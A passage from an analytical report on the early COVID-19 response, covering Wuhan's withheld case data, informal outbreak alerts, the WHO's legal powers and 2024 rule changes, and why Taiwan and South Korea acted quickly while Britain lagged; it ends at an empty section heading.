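Wuhan's published case counts suggested that the outbreak was not growing. The city's health commission reported 59 cases on 5 January, then issued no updates while the city's annual political congress met from 6 to 10 January. On 11 January it cut the total to 41, where it stayed until 16 January, through most of the provincial congress. Li Wenliang, who entered hospital with symptoms on 12 January, later recalled wondering how the bulletins could still deny that medical workers were infected.

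Local officials' concealment of the truth from Beijing explains December fairly well, but January less convincingly. National experts were in Wuhan from 31 December. On 1 January an official of the National Health Commission, the health ministry in Beijing, told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its results, and two days later the commission reportedly ordered institutions not to publish anything about the disease. China CDC raised its emergency response on 6 January and again, to the highest level, on 15 January, without announcing either step. That day, the National Health Commission also sent provinces 63 pages of confidential instructions to act on within five hours, while Wuhan's health commission told the public that the risk of sustained transmission was low.

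Wuhan's mayor later said the law had barred him from releasing information without permission from above. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear who decided to withhold information. Either way, the central government had a poor picture of the outbreak, partly because the case definition was narrow, and it kept its growing alarm from the public. The local report of 30 December mentioned an infected family but concluded that there were no clusters. According to an analysis on the political science site Good Authority, experts from Beijing would probably have recognized human-to-human spread sooner if they had seen that report or talked to the doctors at the main hospitals.

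Other evidence came from outside Wuhan. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller on 13 January, and on 16 January Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, sent Gao evidence of person-to-person transmission. A new national team under Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his role in the SARS epidemic, visited Wuhan on 19 January. The next evening Zhong confirmed on television that the virus spread between people and had infected medical staff.

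### How large was the head start?

The best-known measurement of how far informal channels were ahead of official ones overstates the lead. In *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*, Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020) compared ProMED with two automated systems that search online news, HealthMap, which is run from Boston Children's Hospital and covers human and animal disease, and PADI-web, which was built for animal disease. They found that ProMED reported the outbreak one day before the first official notification and that the other two detected it on the same day.

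ProMED's apparent one-day lead over the health commission comes from a difference in time zones. Its post was timestamped 11:59 p.m. on 30 December in Massachusetts, which was 12:59 p.m. on 31 December in Wuhan. The health commission published its bulletin at 1:38 p.m., so the lead was 39 minutes. The post included the official count of 27 cases because Chinese media had already reported it. Calendar dates also can't establish which of the three systems was fastest.

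BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans airline ticketing data and news in 65 languages, also alerted its clients on 31 December. The software spread news of the outbreak quickly but did not discover it. All these services depended on Chinese journalists, who depended on leaked official notices, which depended on doctors reporting their patients.

Two other data sources, web searches and records of influenza-like illness, probably offered little earlier warning. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* (Dai and Wang, 2020) found that searches for "SARS" on Baidu, China's main search engine, peaked at about 298,000 on 31 December and fell sharply the next day after official reassurance. But the peak came the day after the leak, so people were probably responding to the news rather than to illness around them. The paper also points to an unusual rise in influenza-like illness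 in late 2019. Researchers later tested 640 stored swabs taken from Wuhan patients with such symptoms between October and January, and only nine contained the new virus, so ordinary influenza probably explains most of the rise.

False alarms are harder to assess, because Valentin and colleagues started with an outbreak they knew was real and so could not measure how often the same systems raise the alarm over nothing. People had to discard as irrelevant 58 of the 333 articles that matched words such as "pneumonia" or "Wuhan", which gives some idea of the noise. Almost a third of the relevant articles reached PADI-web partly by luck, because journalists had compared the outbreak to animal diseases such as avian influenza.

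If one in 500 reported clusters of unexplained pneumonia turned out to be a dangerous new virus, a government that closed its borders every time would do so needlessly 499 times out of 500. It makes more sense to respond to an early alert with a measure that causes little disruption. Hong Kong asked its doctors to report pneumonia patients who had been to Wuhan, and by noon on 7 January it had 30 reports, according to ProMED (2020). The city did not confirm its first COVID-19 case until late January, so these seem to have been false alarms, but checking them caused little disruption.

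Most governments did less. The US health agency advised travellers to Wuhan on 6 January to avoid animals and sick people, and began screening at three airports on 17 January. In Wuhan, more than 40,000 households went ahead with a potluck banquet on 18 January, which the mayor defended by citing the judgement that person-to-person transmission was limited. The authorities closed off the city only three days after Zhong's announcement.

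Official confirmation therefore changed policy in China, which the informal alerts had not done. Most other countries still waited even after the WHO had declared an international emergency, which is why the Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". Taiwan and Hong Kong, by contrast, had announced screening by 1 January, using the same public information that everyone else had. Informal networks were good at revealing that the outbreak existed but much worse at establishing how dangerous it was, because officials controlled the hospital records that contained the evidence.

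### ProMED since the pandemic

ProMED came close to collapse three years after its most famous post. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) reported that 21 of ProMED's 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike in August 2023 over a lack of support from its parent organization, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID). ISID had proposed charging the service's 20,000 subscribers. In its *Statement on the future of ProMED*, ISID acknowledged that it was paying some moderators late and wrote that ProMED had always run on a "shoestring budget".

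ProMED survived, and in 2026 it has team members in more than 24 countries, but its finances remain weak. In November 2025, ISID (2025) asked the public for donations to keep it going, citing declining funding for surveillance. Governments and the WHO benefit from ProMED's alerts whether or not they pay for them, which may be one reason it struggles to find money.

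## What could the World Health Organization do, and what did it do?

The WHO could collect information, raise a formal alarm and give advice. It had no right to enter a country, no way to punish a government that hid an outbreak, and no control over borders or medical supplies. In January 2020 it acted cautiously and declared an emergency about a week later than it could have. But most governments did little in the month after the declaration, and their inaction probably did more harm than the WHO's delay.

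### The rules in 2020

The WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005) bound 196 countries when COVID-19 appeared. Article 6 requires a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of any event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A government must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead them to restrict travel or trade. But the 24 hours start only when the government has assessed the event, so a government can postpone the deadline by delaying the assessment.

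Article 9 lets the WHO use unofficial reports, such as news articles or the email from Taiwan. Before acting on one, it has to ask the country concerned for confirmation. The same article requires governments, where practicable, to report infected travellers within 24 hours, so the WHO could learn about Thailand's first case without help from China.

Under Article 10, a country has 24 hours to reply to a WHO request for confirmation and share what it knows. China met this deadline for the WHO's formal request of 3 January, but not for its first message on 1 January. If a country turns down the WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other governments what it knows. Otherwise, Article 11 largely prevents the WHO from passing on a government's own reports until it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading abroad.

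Only the WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Article 12 of the International Health Regulations requires the director-general to consult the affected country first and gives the two 48 hours to agree. Whether or not they agree, the director-general then asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts for advice. The country can present its case to the committee but can't postpone the meeting. The director-general makes the final decision, so China could influence the declaration but not veto it.

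After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations under Article 15, for example on screening or quarantine. The regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and the recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. Article 43 allows governments to go further than the WHO recommends if they have scientific grounds and no milder measure would work as well. A government that turns travellers away or holds them for more than 24 hours must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

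WHO investigators can visit an outbreak only if the government agrees. The regulations contain no fines or other sanctions, and a dispute between two countries goes to binding arbitration only if both have accepted it. The WHO cannot requisition masks or vaccines, or stop a government from banning their export.

### The emergency declaration

The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 22 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. Wuhan then announced that it would shut down its public transport, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the committee back the next day. According to the statement the WHO (2020) issued afterwards, Chinese officials reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. (The statement gives the share who had died as 4%, but 17 out of 557 is 3%.) They also described chains of infection several links long in Wuhan.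 An early estimate was that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others.

Several committee members still thought it was too early to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), partly because the rules offered no intermediate level of alert. The committee asked the WHO to consider creating one.

This reasoning doesn't fit the legal definition well. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. By 23 January, a virus that spread between people had reached at least three other countries, and China was closing off a city of 11 million people. The Independent Panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the definition by the committee's first meeting. Tedros could also have acted without the committee's support, as he did in July 2022 when he declared mpox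 an emergency although most members opposed it.

When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly 14 times as many as a week earlier, though some of the increase came from more testing. Eighteen other countries had 83 cases in total, and seven of those patients had not been to China. This time the committee agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day.

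The committee wrote in the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) that countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. A declaration on 23 January would have brought similar advice a week earlier, but following that advice would still have been voluntary. Since most governments waited more than a month to follow it, probably few would have acted in that extra week.

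The word "pandemic", which Tedros used for the outbreak from 11 March, had no legal meaning under the IHR. It may have prompted governments to act, but by then they could also see the overcrowded hospitals in northern Italy.

### Advice against travel restrictions

On 30 January the committee also advised against any restrictions on travel or trade, and many governments ignored it. By early February the WHO had counted 72 countries with travel restrictions, only 23 of which had sent it an official report. Following the advice was voluntary, but governments were required to justify serious restrictions within 48 hours, and many seem to have disregarded that requirement too.

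The WHO advised against travel bans because a government that expects them has less reason to report an outbreak, and the whole system depends on early reports. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. Other governments may well have concluded that it would be safer not to report a new variant.

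The WHO's advice against travel restrictions was too sweeping for a new virus. Nobody knew in January 2020 that restrictions would fail. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders and quarantined arrivals, and they had some of the lowest death rates in the OECD, though being islands and acting firmly at home also helped. The United States barred most foreign travellers from China in early February, but it still allowed Americans to return and left travel from Europe, the main source of New York's outbreak, open until mid-March.

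The regulations discourage restrictions on travel and trade, but they leave the WHO little to offer a country that reports an outbreak and then loses its tourists and exports. Paying such countries might encourage early reporting more than advice against such restrictions does, because other governments are free to ignore that advice.

### Did the WHO defer to China?

The most common criticism of the WHO is that it repeated what China told it. On 14 January it tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. One of its own experts told reporters the same day that limited transmission was possible, but the tweet got far more attention. The Independent Panel later argued that the WHO and governments should have assumed that a new respiratory disease spread between people until they had evidence that it did not.

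The committee's statement of 30 January also praised China's leaders for their "commitment to transparency" and for quickly sharing the virus's genetic sequence. But the first public genome came from scientists who released it without permission. The praise was therefore misleading to governments that relied on the WHO to judge how far they could trust Chinese data.

WHO officials were less satisfied in private. In recordings of internal meetings from January 2020, which the Associated Press obtained, they complained that China was sharing too little and sometimes gave them information only minutes before it appeared on state television. Defenders of the WHO argue that it had to praise China publicly to keep its access, since Chinese officials could stop cooperating at any time. The WHO could have shared its information with other governments if China had turned down its help. China never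 openly refused, but it cooperated slowly and incompletely, and the regulations had no remedy for that.

The visit to China shows the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. The committee called for an international mission on 23 January, and Tedros flew to Beijing five days later to meet President Xi Jinping. The mission did not begin until 16 February, 24 days after the committee's request. A joint team of 25 Chinese and foreign experts visited several provinces, but only some of them went to Wuhan. They described in detail how China had slowed the outbreak and warned that much of the world was not ready to do the same. They reported little about the first weeks in Wuhan or the virus's animal source, although the committee had wanted the mission to help investigate the source. By the time they published their report at the end of February, Italy had sealed off 11 towns.

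The WHO probably had more room to criticize China than its defenders suggest. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, Gro Harlem Brundtland, then its head, openly criticized the Chinese government for withholding information. The WHO also advised travellers to stay away from Hong Kong and Guangdong province. The regulations at the time gave it no explicit power to do either. China began to release fuller figures later that spring, although a Beijing doctor who exposed the cover-up also deserves credit. But China was far more powerful in 2020, and nobody can know whether public criticism would have brought the mission forward or prevented it.

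Two official evaluations in 2021 drew different lessons. The Independent Panel thought the regulations slowed the WHO down. It wanted the WHO to be able to report outbreaks without a government's approval and to send experts to the site at short notice. The IHR Review Committee, a group of outside experts that the regulations provide for, found most of the regulations sound and blamed countries for not following them. Many had never built the surveillance systems and laboratories they had promised. The committee recommended regular reviews of each country's preparations and a new type of alert for events that fell short of a PHEIC.

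These conclusions differ less than they seem to. Countries neglected their promises partly because the regulations attached no consequences to doing so. But stronger formal powers would work only if governments respected them, and governments had just ignored one of the few binding duties already in the regulations.

### Changes to the law since the pandemic

Governments have since amended the regulations and adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. The United States started the amendment process by submitting proposals in January 2022, and other governments brought the total to more than 300 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*). The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states make decisions, adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024. These amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

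The best-known change is a new level of alarm above the PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and seriously disrupting society or the economy, or is at high risk of doing all three. The disease must also require rapid, coordinated international action. Because a high risk is enough, the director-general could declare one before hospitals were full. COVID-19 would arguably have qualified by the end of January 2020.

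On 23 January 2020, the Emergency Committee's members wanted a way to warn governments before the committee was sure the outbreak was an emergency. A higher level doesn't solve that problem. During the negotiations, governments considered an "early action alert" for this purpose but rejected it. The table compares the main gaps of 2020 with the amended regulations.

| Gap in 2020 | Amended regulations |
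|---|---|
| No alert below a PHEIC | Still none |
| The WHO "may" share information if a country refuses its help and the risk is great enough | It "should" share it in that case |
| No right to enter a country | Unchanged |
| Governments could restrict travel against the WHO's advice | Still allowed; the director-general can help countries settle disagreements |
| No power over medical supplies | The WHO must help countries obtain them, but governments need only assist as far as their laws and resources allow |
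| No sanctions | Still none; a new committee of governments discusses how to apply the rules |

The change from "may" to "should" makes it somewhat harder for the WHO to justify silence, but the rule still applies only when a country has refused help. The new committee was due to first meet from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the campaign group Third World Network, criticized the committee's draft rules for weakening governments' oversight of the regulations and the WHO's staff. Even with stronger rules, the committee would only be able to help countries comply, because it has no power to penalize them.

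The amended regulations also let each country decide how to divide the work between its national and regional governments. Switzerland, for example, accepted the amendments but declared that the federal government or the cantons would carry out certain duties according to the Swiss constitution. A warning from the World Health Organization can therefore still stall between a national government and its regions.

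### Rejections and the US withdrawal

Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) bind every country that does not reject them by the deadline. Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments, including Germany, Canada, Brazil and the United States. Most of them needed more time for their parliaments to approve the changes and planned to accept them later. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy seem to have objected for political reasons.

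The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, reports that some governments objected to the amendments mainly to protect their sovereignty over health policy, and calls the rejections misguided. The text of the amendments supports the South Centre, because the WHO's recommendations are still "non-binding advice" and it still can't order a lockdown or close a border. Countries that rejected the amendments have not accepted the new pandemic emergency level, but the older PHEIC still applies to them, because every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC.

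The US withdrawal from the WHO has larger practical consequences. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19 among other reasons, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The WHO lost its largest funder, and its members had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Countries outside the WHO can take part in the IHR, as the Holy See does, so some exchange of outbreak reports with the United States could continue. But with less money and fewer staff, the WHO will find it harder to check those reports, which American laboratories and disease experts had long helped it do.

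### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and 60 countries then have to ratify it. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

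Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in exchange the companies that use them would share the resulting products. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Declaring the new alarm level would then give the WHO access to supplies, which no declaration did in 2020, when wealthy countries bought up most of the early vaccine doses.

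Governments disagree on how firmly to link the two sides of the exchange. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost all the regional groups that spoke at the September 2026 talks called for binding contracts with manufacturers. Ramakrishnan (2026) described further disputes over which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part.

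*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a "federated model" that African countries have proposed. Samples and data would stay with the country or region that provided them. To use them, a manufacturer would have to accept the provider's terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. This would give poorer countries more bargaining power, but separate terms in each place could slow research. In January 2020, vaccine developers could start work within days because anyone could download the virus's genome. Pakistan's delegate responded to such concerns by saying that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. Both arguments have merit, and the contracts would delay research least if companies signed them before an outbreak.

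After two weeks of talks in November 2026, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the negotiations, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, countries can begin the slower process of ratification without the United States, whose government left the negotiations in 2025.

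## Why did Taiwan and South Korea act so early?

Taiwan and South Korea acted before the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. By then Taiwan had been checking passengers from Wuhan for a month, and South Korean officials had already met test manufacturers. Both governments had handled an earlier coronavirus outbreak badly, Taiwan in 2003 and South Korea in 2015, and had changed their laws afterwards. These reforms explain much of their speed but less of their low death tolls, and they helped little with vaccines or the Omicron variant.

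### Taiwan after SARS

SARS reached Taiwan in March 2003 and seemed under control for a month. On 22 April, seven staff at Taipei's Hoping Hospital developed symptoms. A laundry worker who lived at the hospital had been ill since 12 April, but doctors did not isolate her until the 18th. According to Taipei Times' *April 20 to April 26* (2020), the city government abruptly sealed the hospital on 24 April and ordered more than 1,000 staff and patients to stay inside for two weeks. Nobody had planned how to separate the infected from the healthy, and one nurse tried to jump from the eighth floor. About 150 of Taiwan's 346 confirmed cases reportedly came from this hospital. SARS killed 37 people in Taiwan directly, or 73 including indirect deaths.

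City and national officials also contradicted each other. Jih-haw Chou, the head of Taiwan's disease control agency, recalled that local governments "always fought with the central government" and that people didn't know how to follow its policies (Dorroh, 2020, *How Taiwan Rewrote Its Pandemic Playbook*). *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* reports that some infected travellers concealed where they had been to avoid quarantine. In *SARS in Taiwan*, Chen and colleagues found that the authorities quarantined 151,270 people, of whom only 46, or about one in 3,300, turned out to be probable cases.

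Taiwan then amended its Communicable Disease Control Act to let the cabinet approve a Central Epidemic Command Center during an outbreak. *SARS experience* (2020), from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, explains that the center's commander can direct government agencies at every level, state-owned companies and private organizations. Taiwan was already a unitary state in 2003, but that did not stop its capital from acting alone. The new law settled in advance who would be in charge. The government also opened a permanent headquarters in January 2005, and health workers hold regular drills.

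### Taiwan's first measures against COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, the day it emailed the WHO, Taiwan sent officials onto direct flights from Wuhan to check passengers before they got off. From 5 January it screened suspected cases for 26 known viruses, including SARS. On 15 January it placed the new disease in an open-ended legal category that required doctors to report suspected cases within 24 hours and let the government quarantine people. It activated its command center on 20 January, a day before confirming its first case.

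*Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) lists at least 124 measures in the five weeks from 20 January. The list includes separate travel alerts for individual Chinese provinces, so the total is better evidence of how active the central government was than of how much it achieved.

One of the most useful measures closed the gap that travellers had exploited in 2003. Nearly everyone in Taiwan has national health insurance and carries a card that doctors scan. On 27 January the insurance and immigration agencies linked their databases, which took one day, so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently been in an affected area. Officials also searched the insurance records for people with severe respiratory symptoms who had tested negative for influenza. They retested 113 people and found one with COVID-19, then traced that patient's contacts and found three infected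 relatives.

Taiwan's government banned mask exports on 24 January and began requisitioning masks a week later. From 6 February, each person with a national health insurance card could buy two masks a week for NT$5 (about 17 US cents) apiece. People whose card numbers ended in an odd digit could buy on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and the others on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Wang and colleagues record that postal workers supplied 6,515 pharmacies and soldiers worked on the production lines. Chou said daily output rose from about 1.8 million masks in January to 20 million by the end of May.

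Taiwan was also lucky. Its officials watched the airports more closely than the seaports, and on 31 January they let passengers from the Diamond Princess cruise ship spend the day ashore. The ship soon turned out to have a large outbreak. The government published a list of 50 places the passengers might have visited and asked anyone who might have met them to watch for symptoms. *Containing COVID-19 Among 627,386 Persons in Contact With the Diamond Princess* reports that none of these potential contacts had a confirmed infection after 14 days.

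### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman returned to South Korea from Bahrain with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. He visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS. The outbreak reached 186 cases and killed 38 people, though some accounts give 36 deaths. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, reports that five patients infected 153 of the others, and that one of the five infected 85. The government at first withheld the names of the affected hospitals, so people could not avoid them.

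Testing was also too slow. The national disease agency ran every test itself until 30 May, when it brought in 17 regional government laboratories. Forty hospitals joined on 6 June, when cases were already falling but demand for tests was still rising. No test kit had official approval, so hospitals had to use products intended for research and work out which were accurate. Three officials of the agency describe these problems in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025).

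The national legislature responded with a law requiring the government to disclose information during an outbreak. The government also set up a 24-hour emergency centre staffed by epidemiologists and created a procedure for approving test kits quickly in an emergency. Officials first used the procedure in 2016, for Zika and MERS. They took about 60 days to approve Zika kits and get private laboratories running, but they could reuse most of the steps for COVID-19.

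On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had only four known cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 companies from their Lunar New Year holidays to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. They promised quick approval for a working test, according to Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a reprinted Reuters report. Two days later the disease agency published its own test method for the companies to follow, and on 4 February it announced the first approval. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had trained their staff, passed a proficiency check and started testing. Ten days after the agency invited applications, national capacity had risen from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day.

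On 18 February officials reported a case linked to a large church in Daegu, and they soon decided to test about 9,000 of its members. That many tests would have taken the country four and a half days at its old capacity, but took less than half a day at the new one. By 18 March, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while the United States, which had found its first case at about the same time, had run about 60,000 tests. Relative to population, South Korea had done about 30 times as much testing. Its new cases had fallen from a peak of 909 a day to 93.

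In both 2015 and 2020, South Korea took 18 days from the first case to bring in hospital laboratories on a large scale. In 2020, however, the laboratories had approved kits and opened before the first large outbreak. The kits were a result of the reforms, but the timing was partly luck, because the Daegu cluster did not appear until 11 days after the laboratories opened.

An emergency approval law was not enough by itself. The United States had one and also approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February. But Kim explains that Congress wrote the American law after the anthrax attacks of 2001, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to people exposed to a biological weapon. Once the government declared an emergency, laboratories that developed their own tests faced more scrutiny than usual. The US drug regulator eased this scrutiny only on 29 February, after the government's own test proved faulty.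 South Korea accepted more risk by approving kits after about a week, and it checked their results against its own.

### National decisions and local work

Both governments made some decisions nationally and left much of the work to others, as the table shows.

| Task | National government | Other organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Travel records (Taiwan) | Linked the insurance and immigration databases | Doctors and pharmacists checked patients' travel history |
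| Masks (Taiwan) | Set the price and ration, banned exports, requisitioned output | Factories made the masks, pharmacies sold them, and volunteer programmers mapped the remaining stock |
| Quarantine (Taiwan) | Set the rules and fines | Local officials phoned people daily and arranged meals |
| Testing (South Korea) | Published a method, approved kits, checked laboratories | Companies made the kits, and private laboratories and hospitals used them |
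| Sample collection (South Korea) | Issued guidelines | Local governments ran drive-through stations |

National decisions made the most sense where everyone needed to use the same standard. If each Korean hospital had chosen its own test kit, as in 2015, nobody could have been sure that a negative result meant the same thing in every city. But one national laboratory could not have run 20,000 tests a day, so the testing itself had to be spread across many laboratories. Elinor Ostrom found a similar division of work in policing.

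These systems included many organizations but were less polycentric than they looked. Taiwanese mask factories could not refuse a requisition, and Korean laboratories had to meet the agency's standards before they could test. The pharmacies and laboratories added capacity but were not an independent check on national policy. If the command center had misjudged the virus in January, local governments would have had little legal authority to act differently.

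### What a delay costs

Suppose that 100 people catch a virus today and that the number of new infections doubles every three days. After t days, the number is

100 × 2^(t/3)

If infections double every three days, they multiply by 2^(7/3), or about 5, in one week and by about 25 in two. A government that would have started with 100 infections therefore starts with 504 if it waits one week and about 2,540 if it waits two.

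The delay also multiplies everything that follows. Suppose that the government's measures then reduce spread so that each infected person infects 0.7 others on average. Starting from N infections, the outbreak will total

N × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = N / 0.3

before it dies out. That makes about 330 infections if the government acts at once, 1,680 if it waits a week and 8,470 if it waits two, even though the measures are equally effective in each case.

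Measures such as contact tracing would probably work less well after a delay. If 100 patients each have 20 contacts and cases grow about fivefold each week, health workers have to find 2,000 people at the start, about 10,000 after one week and about 50,000 after two. A team that can trace 5,000 contacts would be overwhelmed after a week, and the government might then have to close businesses and schools instead. Taiwan and South Korea avoided national lockdowns partly because they started while tracing was still manageable.

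How much a delay matters depends on the doubling time. If infections double every six days instead of three, a week's delay multiplies them by only 2.2. The formula also fails over long periods, because people change their behaviour when they see others fall ill. At a three-day doubling time, infections would grow about 100,000-fold in 50 days, which would not happen in a real epidemic. South Korea's 50-day improvement on its Zika response is therefore better judged by dates than by the formula. At the Zika pace, the private laboratories would have opened in late March, four weeks after the peak in Daegu.

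### How much did experience matter?

Several studies have found that places that had been through outbreaks of other diseases did better against COVID-19. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (2022) found that countries with SARS experience had significantly better results. It cites research by Ru and colleagues, who used Google searches and the timing of national restrictions to show that people and governments in those countries reacted sooner.

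SARS mostly hit East Asia, so its effect is hard to separate from other things that countries there have in common, such as the habit of wearing masks. Japan had no confirmed SARS cases in 2003, yet by the end of 2022 it had 45 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 62 in South Korea and 66 in Taiwan, according to *Lessons learned from Taiwan’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024). Japan also had the oldest population of the three.

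Canada is another difficult case. SARS killed 44 people there, and *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* describes an outbreak of more than 100 cases that began in one Toronto hospital. Canada created a national public health agency in 2004, but by the end of 2020 COVID-19 had killed about 400 of every million Canadians, compared with 18 per million in South Korea and fewer than one in Taiwan. Canada's provinces run health care, and the auditor general found in 2021 that the agency still had not settled how they would share case data with it. Many of the deaths were in care homes, though, and better data alone would not have protected the residents.

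*Why were some countries more successful than others* (2023) points out that the United States had also dealt with SARS and MERS and still handled COVID-19 badly. But nobody died of SARS there, and only two people caught MERS. An outbreak may need to do serious damage before politicians will rewrite the law. Even then, they may fix only part of the problem. *COVID-19 in South Korea* (2020) reports that many Korean experts thought the preparations after MERS were inadequate, partly because the government had not built specialized hospitals for infectious diseases.

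Geography also helped. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so nearly all travellers arrived at airports and seaports, where officials could check them. But the United Kingdom is also an island state, and it did badly in the first year. South Korea did not ban most travellers from China early on, so closed borders cannot explain its initial success.

People in both places also accepted surveillance that might have met more resistance elsewhere. South Korean investigators used phone locations, card payments and security cameras to trace contacts. Taiwan tracked quarantined people through their phones and could fine them up to NT$300,000 (about US$10,000) for breaking the rules. The legal scholar Shin-Rou Lin describes concerns that three years of mass quarantine weakened the rule of law. Taiwan also threatened fines of up to NT$3 million for spreading false news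 about the epidemic. Such powers can also suppress an early warning, as happened in Wuhan.

Experience with earlier outbreaks probably helped both governments act faster, since officials used specific laws and procedures they had created after those outbreaks. It is much less certain how many lives this experience saved, because geography, public habits and surveillance also helped, and two successful countries are too few to separate their effects.

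### Vaccines and Omicron

Taiwan's early success did not prepare it for the later stages of the pandemic. Most people there did not get a first vaccine dose until after the summer of 2021. Hsieh and colleagues blame purchasing problems, and Taiwan's government also accused China of blocking a deal with the German manufacturer BioNTech. In May 2021, critics faulted the slow rollout after infections among airline crew, who were supposed to be vaccinated early.

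Taiwan had recorded only 853 deaths by 25 March 2022, according to *The Collateral Effect of COVID-19*. It then relaxed its restrictions as Omicron spread, without a clear plan for the transition, and the surge overwhelmed its health system. By the end of the year, the total had reached about 15,000. Older people died at the highest rates. South Korea's wave peaked in late March 2022, when about one person in 19 had a confirmed infection in a single week.

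Delaying the virus still saved many lives, because most people had been vaccinated by the time they caught it. At the end of 2022, Taiwan's COVID-19 death rate was about a fifth of that of the United States. But its command center was better at keeping the virus out than at deciding how to relax its controls.

South Korea's emergency approval law had a similar limit. It covered test kits, which had been scarce during MERS, but not vaccines or drugs. Kim contrasts South Korea's slow authorization of COVID-19 vaccines with the quick authorization in the United States, which used a law designed for medicines. Each government was fastest at the task it had learned to prepare for in its previous emergency. Taiwan and South Korea were fortunate that coronaviruses had also caused their last serious outbreaks, while Britain had prepared mainly for influenza.

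## What happened when a strong central government was wrong?

In Britain and China, strong central governments made mistakes that affected almost everyone under their authority. The British government usually corrected its mistakes within weeks or months, but often only after infections had risen sharply. China's leaders contained the virus for two years, then kept the same policy for most of a third year, although a new variant had made it far more damaging. When they abandoned it in December 2022, many older people were still not fully vaccinated.

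England has no devolved government, unlike Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so ministers in London made the rules for its 56 million people, about 84% of the UK population.

### Britain's plan for influenza

The fullest record of Britain's response comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the UK's four governments had only one pandemic strategy between them, which dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The strategy assumed that a new virus would spread whatever officials did, so it concentrated on coping with illness and death and gave officials little reason to build mass testing or contact tracing.

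*UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic* (Ireland, 2024) reports that Hallett said the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In her report, she also called the planning bodies "labyrinthine in their complexity", so a centralized state lacked a clear chain of command. She criticized groupthink among the scientists who advised on preparations.

During the pandemic, ministers relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* praises the quality and speed of SAGE's advice but finds that the government never gave it clear objectives. The Inquiry wants SAGE to recruit experts openly and include the devolved governments.

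British scientists had a reliable test in January 2020. But the country lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, and on 12 March the government stopped testing most people outside hospitals. By then, South Korea had been using private laboratories for a month. Hallett concluded that British decision-makers were "effectively blind" to the spread of the virus (Eichler, 2026, *Covid Inquiry*).

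### A tracing service that bypassed councils

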